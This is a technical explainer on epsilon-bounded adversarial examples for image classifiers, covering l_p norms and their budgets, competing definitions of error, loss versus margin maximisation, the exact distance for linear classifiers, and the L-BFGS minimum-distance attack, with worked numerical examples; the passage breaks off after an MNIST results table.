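# Epsilon-bounded adversarial examples: the l_p definition, the attacks and the rules for adversaries

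## Images as vectors, classifiers and the l_p norms

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most research on the subject deals with image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, and with fooling them by changing a correctly classified picture so little that the change should make no difference. Researchers measure the size of the change with one of a family of measures called the l_p norms, and they fix in advance the largest size they allow, ε (epsilon). A changed picture that fools the classifier within this limit is an ε-bounded adversarial example.

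The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It classified the original photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern, it classified the photograph as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a human. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the pattern is too faint for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store.

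### Images, classifiers and the input gradient

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A grey pixel holds one number for its brightness, and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. Listing all the numbers in a fixed order turns the image into a vector x with d entries, a point in [0,1]^d. A grey image of h by w pixels has d = hw and a colour image has d = 3hw, in the notation of Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Below, "value" means one entry of this vector, so a colour pixel has three values.

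A classifier f is a function that takes such a vector and returns a label. A neural network first computes one score, or logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the label with the largest number, in this case the first. The "confidence" in the panda case is this softmax number, which does not directly measure how often the network is right.

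A loss function J(θ, x, y) scores the network's answer with a single number, where θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the softmax probability for the correct label. For the original panda photograph, the loss is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. For the perturbed photograph, "gibbon" had 99.3%, which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96.

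A training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attack can instead hold the parameters θ fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the image. The result, the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), has one entry for each value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the entry is 2, adding 0.01 to the value adds roughly 0.02 to the loss. For a small change δ to the whole image, the loss changes by about the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. Goodfellow and colleagues note that backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes this gradient efficiently.

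### The three datasets

Most of the figures in this literature come from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Values per image (d) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

MNIST is the easiest of these datasets because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 6,000 for each label. *SORA* (2026) uses the standard split of 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, and its d depends on the model's input resolution, which is most commonly 224 by 224.

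### Four ways to measure a change

Call the unaltered, correctly labelled image the starting point, x, and the altered image x′. The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x. For p of 1 or more, its l_p norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the formula adds up the absolute changes. With p = 2, it gives ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry increasingly dominates the sum, and the limit, l_∞, is the largest absolute change to any single value. The l_0 measure, which the formula does not cover, counts the entries that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ doubles any norm of δ but leaves this count unchanged. Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than individual values, so a colour pixel counts once even if all three of its values changed.

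Take δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Two entries differ from zero, so l_0 is 2. The l_1 norm is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the l_2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the l_∞ norm is 0.4. Here it is between two other vectors of the same Euclidean length:

| δ | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

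As the change spreads over more values, l_1 rises and l_∞ falls. For any vector, l_∞ is at most l_2, and l_2 is at most l_1. The reverse bounds depend on d, the number of values. The l_2 norm is at most √d times l_∞, and the l_1 norm is at most d times l_∞. The last row reaches both limits. The factor √d is only 2 for four values, but 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet, which is why budgets in different norms look so different.

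None of the four measures depends on where the entries of δ are. Shuffling them leaves every number in δ's row unchanged, so scattered faint specks and a solid stroke across a face can have the same size.

### The shape of each ball

The ball of radius ε contains every valid image whose distance from the starting point is at most ε. For an image with only two values, the l_2 ball is a disc, the l_∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the l_1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three values, they become a sphere, a cube and an octahedron.

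In higher dimensions the l_∞ ball is still a box. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as "coordinatewise", since each value can move anywhere within its own interval regardless of the others. The box has 2^d corners, and at each of them every value has moved by the full ε. The l_1 ball has only 2d corners, and at each of them one value has moved by the full ε while the rest are unchanged.

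In two dimensions, the set allowed by an l_0 budget of one change is a cross made of a horizontal and a vertical line through the starting point. The set is not convex. If one pixel is changed in one copy of an image and a different pixel in another copy, the average of the two copies has two changed pixels, which is over budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) adds a second difficulty. A single permitted change can be large, since the pixel may take any value, and the input gradient is then a poor guide to its effect. On nine CIFAR-10 models, early in the search, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of rewriting one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. Still, changing a few pixels may be enough. On a small MNIST network, the best method in *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) changed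 about 11 of the 784 pixels on average.

The definition also requires the altered image to be valid, meaning that it lies in [0,1]^d, so only the part of the ball inside that box is usable. *Mind the box* (2021) shows that this restriction matters most for l_1, where the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. At a corner of the full l_1 ball, one value would change by 12, but the box allows a change of at most 1.

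Even after the cut, an l_1 budget allows large changes to a few values, but attacks don't depend on them much, at least against ordinary models. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 budget and added a cap on the change to each value. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The capped attacks spread the same total change over more of the image. Results were less uniform for models trained on adversarial examples.

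### The customary budgets

Researchers could use any p and any ε, but p = 2 and p = ∞ remain the most popular choices, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A few values of the budget ε also recur. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an l_∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with l_∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, plus an l_2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. It took these budgets from earlier papers and assumed that no change of that size alters the true label, an assumption that needs separate examination. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard still used these budgets, with 98 models for CIFAR-10 under l_∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 under l_2 and 30 for ImageNet.

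The table converts each budget into steps of 1/255, the smallest difference that an 8-bit file records, and into Euclidean length.

| Dataset and norm | ε | Change per value if spread evenly (steps) | Largest change to one value (steps) | Largest possible l_2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 127.5 | 0.50 |
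| CIFAR-10, l_1 | 12 | 1.0 | 255 | 3.46 |
| ImageNet, l_∞ | 4/255 | 4 | 4 | 6.09 |

Under the ImageNet budget, each value can move half as far as under the CIFAR-10 budget, but the total change can have 3.5 times the Euclidean length because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. The MNIST budget is much larger than either, and it is not far from the point where an l_∞ budget stops making sense. Mądry and colleagues observe that an adversary who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

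On CIFAR-10, the l_∞ budget of 8/255 and the l_2 budget of 0.5 overlap, but neither contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with l_2 length √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74, which is more than three times the l_2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 uses the whole l_2 budget and is about sixteen times the l_∞ budget. Both changes are possible on any image, because a value between 0 and 1 can always move by at least 0.5 in one direction. Within the l_2 budget, an adversary can change at most 254 values by the full 8/255.

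So Bunzel is a little misleading in calling the l_2 budget of 0.5 a weaker threat than the l_∞ budget of 8/255. It can be weaker in the sense that attacks succeed less often. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on l_∞-bounded adversarial examples. It correctly labelled 48.1% of test images under the l_∞ attack, 59.8% under the l_2 attack and 7.7% under an l_1 attack with a budget of 12. The protection from l_∞ training carried over partly to l_2 attacks and hardly at all to l_1 attacks, which is a strong reason to always quote a robustness figure with its norm.

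Using the same number for an l_2 budget and an l_∞ budget does not make them comparable, because the l_2 ball of any radius sits inside the l_∞ ball of that radius. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) suggests matching the volumes of the balls instead. For an l_∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the l_2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 0.84. Even so, the two balls can contain different images. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) bounds the share of one ball that lies inside the other at about 98% in two dimensions and 10^−578 at the dimension of CIFAR-10. Drawings of discs and squares are therefore good for remembering what each norm permits but very bad for judging how much the balls overlap in high dimensions.

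### ε and the pixel scale

Interpreting ε requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 in the same paper, but the second is the smaller change because it is on a scale from 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1. The panda perturbation had ε = 0.007. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be nearly two steps of an 8-bit file, but Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers, on which it corresponds to one step. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so comparing it with 8/255 requires knowing what the preprocessing did.

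Standardised data are the most common source of error. Many training programs subtract the mean of the training images and divide by their standard deviation s, which turns a change of ε into a change of ε/s. If s is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 32/255 on the standardised scale. A programmer who mistakenly applies 8/255 to the standardised values is testing a budget of only 2/255 on the original scale, and the model will look much more robust than it is. *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for running attacks, avoids this problem by dividing every difference by the width of the allowed range. However, its squared and absolute distances are averages over all values, whereas the l_2 and l_1 norms use sums.

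### The adversary's goal and access

A norm and a budget define what an adversary may change, but not what the adversary wants or knows. In a targeted attack, the adversary seeks one particular wrong label. For example, *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) made the network SqueezeNet label a golden retriever "cabbage butterfly", having changed the target from the demonstration code's original "great white shark". In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. A white-box adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the input gradient directly. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

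## What counts as an ε-bounded adversarial example

The full definition adds conditions on the classifier's answers to the norm and budget. Take a classifier f, a starting point x with correct label y, and a budget ε in some l_p norm. An image x′ is an ε-bounded adversarial example for f at x if it meets four conditions:

1. f(x) = y
2. ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε
3. x′ lies in [0,1]^d
4. f(x′) ≠ y

This is the untargeted version. For a targeted attack, the last condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the chosen wrong label.

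### What each condition excludes

The condition f(x) = y excludes images that the classifier already gets wrong. Many authors leave it out. Zhao requires only that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, so a misclassified image is its own adversarial example, since δ = 0 is within every budget. That is odd for a single image but convenient for a whole test set, because the error rate under attack then includes the ordinary errors and can never be lower than the ordinary error rate. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) subtracts the ordinary errors instead. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of test images correctly and an adversary can fool it on 40% of all test images, counting only those it had right. The error rate is then 50% by Zhao's definition and 40% by the one in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*.

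The distance condition excludes every image that is too far from the starting point, however misleading. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes a photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". Goodfellow counts the photo as an adversarial example because the photographer deliberately looked for a strange context. But there is no unaltered picture to compare it with, so there is no δ to measure. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, call an adversarial example "grounded" if someone made it from an existing harmless input. An ε-bounded adversarial example is a grounded one whose distance from that input is at most ε.

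The third condition excludes vectors that are not images, such as one with a pixel brighter than white. Excluding them can change the answer, as a worked example below shows.

The condition f(x′) ≠ y excludes failed attempts, but usage is split. Goodfellow prefers defining adversarial examples by intent, so that an input designed to cause a mistake still counts if the model gets it right. If failed attempts were excluded, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Goodfellow and colleagues used the intent-based definition in 2014 when they reported that a network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples on MNIST. The other 10.6% were inside the ball but would not meet all four conditions.

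### Three meanings of "error"

The fourth condition compares the classifier's prediction on the altered image, f(x′), with y, the label of the starting point. Other definitions compare it with the classifier's prediction on the starting point, or with the true label of the altered image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found all three comparisons in the literature and named them in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. A *corrupted instance* error means f(x′) ≠ c(x), where c(x) is the true label of an image x. A *prediction change* means f(x′) ≠ f(x). An *error region* error means f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

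The table shows how they come apart for a handwritten 3.

| What happens | f(x) | c(x′) | f(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise fools the model | 3 | 3 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Faint noise leaves an old mistake in place | 5 | 3 | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Faint noise happens to correct a mistake | 5 | 3 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Pen strokes make the 3 an 8, and the model outputs 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | yes | yes | no |
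| Pen strokes make the 3 an 8, and the model outputs 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | no | no | yes |

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions differ only where the model misclassifies the original input. Requiring f(x) = y excludes those cases and makes the two definitions identical. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions differ only where the perturbation changes the true label. The prediction-change and error-region definitions can differ for either reason. An accurate model is rarely wrong, and perturbations within a small budget rarely change the true label, so the three definitions nearly coincide, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out.

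The two measures can also give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of random bits. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the first 4 bits are all 1, but a program has learned to answer "yes" only when the first 100 bits are all 1. On a typical string, both answers are "no". An adversary has to flip every 0 among the first 100 bits to change the program's answer, which takes about 50 flips on average. Flipping only the zeros among the first 4 bits, about 2 flips, makes the correct answer "yes" while the program still answers "no". The program is therefore very robust by the prediction-change measure but fragile by the error-region measure. As in the last row of the table, it fails to respond to a change that matters.

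If a classifier is perfect (f = c everywhere), it has no error region, so no adversary can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, an adversary succeeds against the same classifier whenever the true label changes inside the ball, even though the classifier's answer is right. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* instead avoids the problem by counting only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, which excludes the cases in the last two rows of the table.

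I think Diochnos and colleagues are right about what "error" should mean, but such errors are hard to measure in practice because nobody has labelled x′. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition because the error region is usually impossible to measure, and Goodfellow gives the same reason for using norm balls. Human labelling of every attack image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearest labelled image and choose ε so that the copied label should still be correct. Diochnos and colleagues accept this as a way to estimate errors and object only to defining errors this way. The ε-bounded definition does define them this way, so its "errors" are real only where the copied label is right.

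### Smallest change, any error, highest loss

Researchers turn the definition into three different computing problems. The *minimum-distance* problem is to find the shortest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The *existence* problem fixes ε and has a yes-or-no answer: either some valid δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε causes an error, or none does. The *loss-maximisation* problem also fixes ε, but looks for the perturbation with the highest loss:

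$$\max_{\delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

A solution to the minimum-distance problem settles the existence problem for every budget at once. Let r be the length of the shortest δ that causes an error. If r ≤ ε, that δ is within the budget, so the answer is yes. If r > ε, any error within the budget would come from a perturbation shorter than r, which contradicts the choice of r, so the answer is no. (Sometimes errors begin just beyond a boundary and no shortest δ exists. Then r is the limit of their lengths, and the answer at ε = r is also no.)

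Finding the minimum distance r by solving the existence problem means solving it for several values of ε, because each answer shows only which side of ε the distance is on. If r is between 0 and 0.5, halving the interval ten times locates it to within 0.0005. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) justifies using a fixed bound by the difficulty of finding the exact minimum. But an exact method for the existence problem could also be used to find the minimum by halving, so the fixed bound does not remove the difficulty.

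Real attacks rarely solve either problem exactly. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.02, an adversarial example exists for every budget of 0.02 or more. Whether one exists for a budget of 0.01 remains unknown, because a better search might find a closer error.

Loss maximisation is popular because it gives the search a slope to follow. Whether f(x′) differs from y is a matter of 0 or 1, and almost everywhere a tiny change to the image leaves it as it was. The loss changes smoothly, but the highest loss need not be at an error. Suppose a ball contains two candidate images and the classifier has three labels:

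| Candidate | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Loss | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.92 | no |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | yes |

A perfect loss maximiser returns A, which the classifier labels correctly, and misses the error at B. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, while an error depends on whether another label has a higher probability.

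The size of the gap depends on the number of labels, K. If the correct label has a probability above 1/2, no other label can have a higher one. If its probability is below 1/K, the others average more than 1/K, so at least one must beat it. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, therefore guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above ln K guarantees an error. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. With two labels there is no gap, but ln K is 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which one output is almost uniform over all K labels with the correct one barely ahead, and another splits almost evenly between the correct label and a wrong one that is barely ahead. With 1,000 labels, the first output is correct but has about ten times the loss of the second,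 which is wrong.

The remedy is to maximise the margin, which is the largest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier errs. In the table, it is ln(0.35/0.40) = −0.13 for A and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for B, so maximising it selects B. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin in the ball is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. Their method searches separately for each wrong label and keeps the best result. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli had already formulated untargeted attacks as maximising this difference.

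Loss maximisation is still sound in one direction. Mądry and colleagues argue that if the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can fool the network. By the threshold above, if the highest loss anywhere in the ball is below 0.69, the network labels every image in the ball correctly. But an attack finds a high loss without proving that it is the highest.

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

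One can solve the minimum-distance problem by hand for a linear classifier. With two labels, +1 and −1, the classifier is f(x) = sign(w·x + b), where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The sum w·x + b is the score, and the boundary between the labels is where the score equals zero.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits that change:

$$|w \cdot \delta| \leq \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

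The l_q norm is called the dual of the l_p norm. The dual of l_∞ is l_1, the dual of l_1 is l_∞, and l_2 is its own dual. To reach the boundary, the adversary has to change the score by |w·x + b|, so δ must have a length of at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always achieves equality, which gives the distance:

$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

Each dual norm reflects how the adversary can best use its budget. Under an l_∞ budget, the adversary can change every value by up to ε, so the maximum total effect is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under an l_1 budget, the adversary does best to use the whole budget on the value whose weight has the largest absolute value.

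With w = (3, −4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), the score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the label is +1.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Shortest δ | Point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−1/7, 1/7) | (0.857, 0.643) |
| l_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, 0.16) | (0.88, 0.66) |
| l_1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, 0.25) | (1, 0.75) |

At each of these points the score is zero, and moving slightly further makes it negative. With a budget of 0.18, an adversarial example exists under the l_∞ norm but not under the other two.

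The formula does not include the requirement that x′ be a valid image. The distances here are still correct because all three boundary points have values between 0 and 1. If b = −2 instead, the score becomes −1, and the adversary has to raise it. The shortest l_∞ perturbation would be (1/7, −1/7), but the first value is already 1 and cannot go up. The adversary has to lower the second value alone, by 1/4. The l_∞ distance is then 1/4 rather than 1/7, and a budget of 0.18 is no longer enough. In general, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to a valid image that is misclassified.

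### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why imperceptible changes can fool a classifier. If the weights have average size m, then ‖w‖_1 = md, and an l_∞ budget of ε can move the score by εmd. The effect on the score grows with d, even though no single value changes by more than ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the adversary can move the score by 0.25 for an MNIST-sized image, 0.96 for a CIFAR-10-sized image and 47 for an ImageNet-sized image.

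Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size m and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the score is εm√d. For an ImageNet image that is 0.12, which is 388 times smaller than 47. So a classifier can be stable under visible noise and still fail under a much fainter pattern that pushes every value in the harmful direction.

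Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model, logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images in which they had moved each pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. They suggested that neural networks fail for the same reason. Designers build these networks from parts that behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. Researchers had previously attributed the failures to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

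The argument requires the score to be small compared with ‖w‖_1, the sum of the weights' absolute values. This happens when a classifier combines many weak clues, but a large d does not guarantee it. For example, if b = 0 and we replace each pixel of an image with four copies that keep its weight, then d, the score and ‖w‖_1 all become four times as large, and the l_∞ distance to the boundary stays the same.

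In Zhao's model of that situation, each of many features has a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 independent features, one feature alone indicates the right label 54% of the time, but a classifier that averages them all is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary can exploit the same weak features that make the classifier accurate. Shifting every feature by 0.2 towards the wrong label reverses the sign of each mean and makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time, although each shift is only a fifth of the feature's standard deviation.

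Some results do not assume a linear model. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for any classification problem on uniformly random strings of n bits, and any classifier with a 1% error rate, an adversary who can flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error rate to 50%. For 10,000 bits that is 117 flips. The proof uses the error-region definition, so it counts only inputs that the classifier actually gets wrong. But photographs are very different from uniformly random strings. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that as resolution rises, the images of one class occupy an exponentially shrinking part of the space, which undermines the assumptions of most such proofs. When they compared the same pictures at different resolutions, adversarial examples still became easier to construct as d grew. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

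Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different geometric explanation. They measured the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one label with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. A set that extends in so many dimensions is close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This is a correlation, and it is compatible with the linear argument, because a linear classifier's confident region is everything on one side of a plane and so also has full dimension.

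### How the definition developed

The distance limit came from computer security. Biggio and Roli trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that changing a few words could fool a linear filter while leaving the message readable. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. A classifier gives each input a score g, with positive scores for malicious inputs, and the adversary minimises g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max. The distance d represents the adversary's effort, not how visible the change is.

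The limit in their experiments depended on the task. To get a 3 classified as a 7, they allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, an l_1 budget of about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. For malicious PDF files, d_max was the number of keywords the adversary could add. Removing keywords could corrupt the file, so they allowed only additions to meet the valid-input condition. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear classifier almost every time. They pushed the score as low as the budget allowed because a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

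Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also posed the minimum-distance problem, which is to find the smallest l_2 change that gives an image a chosen label l while keeping every pixel in [0,1]. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks had learned and expected to see visible changes to the object or background. *Intriguing properties* uses ε for the radius within which one would expect a network to keep giving the correct label, and its examples showed that this expectation was wrong. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) classifies its definition of an adversarial example as a prediction-change definition.

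Goodfellow and colleagues switched to the l_∞ norm in 2014 and based ε on the precision of the image file, since a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the file to record. Their ε of 0.25 for MNIST was far above that precision. They justified it on the grounds that the pixels are essentially ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits.

Mądry and colleagues made the set of allowed perturbations, S, part of the specification in 2017. They used an l_∞ ball for S and defined the adversary's task as maximising the loss within it. The designer's task is then to choose parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average:

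$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

This put attack and defence into one formula and returned to the fixed limit that Biggio and colleagues had used. Biggio and Roli had also argued for such a limit, because the smallest perturbation is useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but a security test should assume that the adversary uses the whole budget.

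The 2026 paper *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* states all four conditions for an adversarial example, starting from a point x_org that the classifier g correctly assigns to class c.

$$\arg\max_{k} g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad z \in \mathcal{B}_{\epsilon}(x_{\text{org}})$$

where the ball contains the valid inputs at a distance of less than ε. The optimisation problem a few lines later allows a distance of exactly ε, a difference that matters only if the nearest error is exactly on the edge. Other recent statements are looser. *SDM* (2026) requires a wrong label within the budget but does not require the classifier to be right about the starting point. Zhao's book uses two meanings of error in one chapter. Its adversarial examples have f(x′) ≠ y, but its "robust radius" is the distance to the nearest change of prediction. For an image that the classifier already gets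 wrong, the unchanged image is then an adversarial example, while the robust radius can still be large.

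## Attacks that look for the smallest change: L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance to the nearest error. Neural networks have no such formula, so Szegedy and colleagues had to search for it. Their 2013 attack addresses the targeted form of the minimum-distance problem, where r is the perturbation and l the chosen wrong label:

$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,\; x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

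The smallest change is hard to find because the condition f(x + r) = l is either met or not, which gives the search no slope to follow. The images that a network labels l can also form a region of almost any shape, so a search can settle on a point that is closer to x than any nearby point in the region, even when a much closer one exists elsewhere.

### Trading size against loss

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

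$$\min_{r} \; c\,|r| + J(\theta, x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss here uses the target label l, so lowering the loss makes the network more confident in l. The constant c sets the weight of the distance penalty.

To minimise this sum they used L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a standard optimiser. Plain gradient descent chooses each step using only the gradient at the current point, while L-BFGS also compares the last few gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing. The "box-constrained" version they used keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 throughout.

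The attack repeats this minimisation for different values of c. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c whose solution has the label l, but this is the wrong way round. Suppose r₁ is the best perturbation at price c₁, r₂ is the best at a higher price c₂, and J₁ and J₂ are their losses. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

$$c_1|r_1| + J_1 \leq c_1|r_2| + J_2, \qquad c_2|r_2| + J_2 \leq c_2|r_1| + J_1$$

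Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so |r₂| ≤ |r₁|. A larger c therefore never gives a longer perturbation, and the attack needs the largest c that still produces the label l.

The linear classifier from the earlier worked example, with w = (3, −4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), shows this in numbers. Its score is 1, and the true l_2 distance to the boundary is 0.2. If the loss for the target label −1 is ln(1 + e^score), the solutions are:

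| c | Length of r | Probability of target label | Label reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.477 | 0.80 | yes |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.60 | yes |
| 2.4 | 0.216 | 0.52 | yes |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.40 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 | no |

As c rises towards 2.5, the length of the perturbation falls towards 0.2. Searching for the smallest c instead would push c towards zero and make the perturbation ever longer.

The method finds the exact answer here because the loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Szegedy and colleagues point out that the loss of a neural network is not convex, so their attack only approximates the shortest perturbation.

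### The 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of various subjects so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, measured as the root-mean-square change, which is the l_2 norm divided by √d. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.0065 is about 1.7 steps of an 8-bit file.

They measured more carefully on MNIST, recording the average distortion that reduced each network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Multiplying this distortion by √784 = 28 converts it to an l_2 norm.

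| Network | Ordinary test error | Distortion | l_2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
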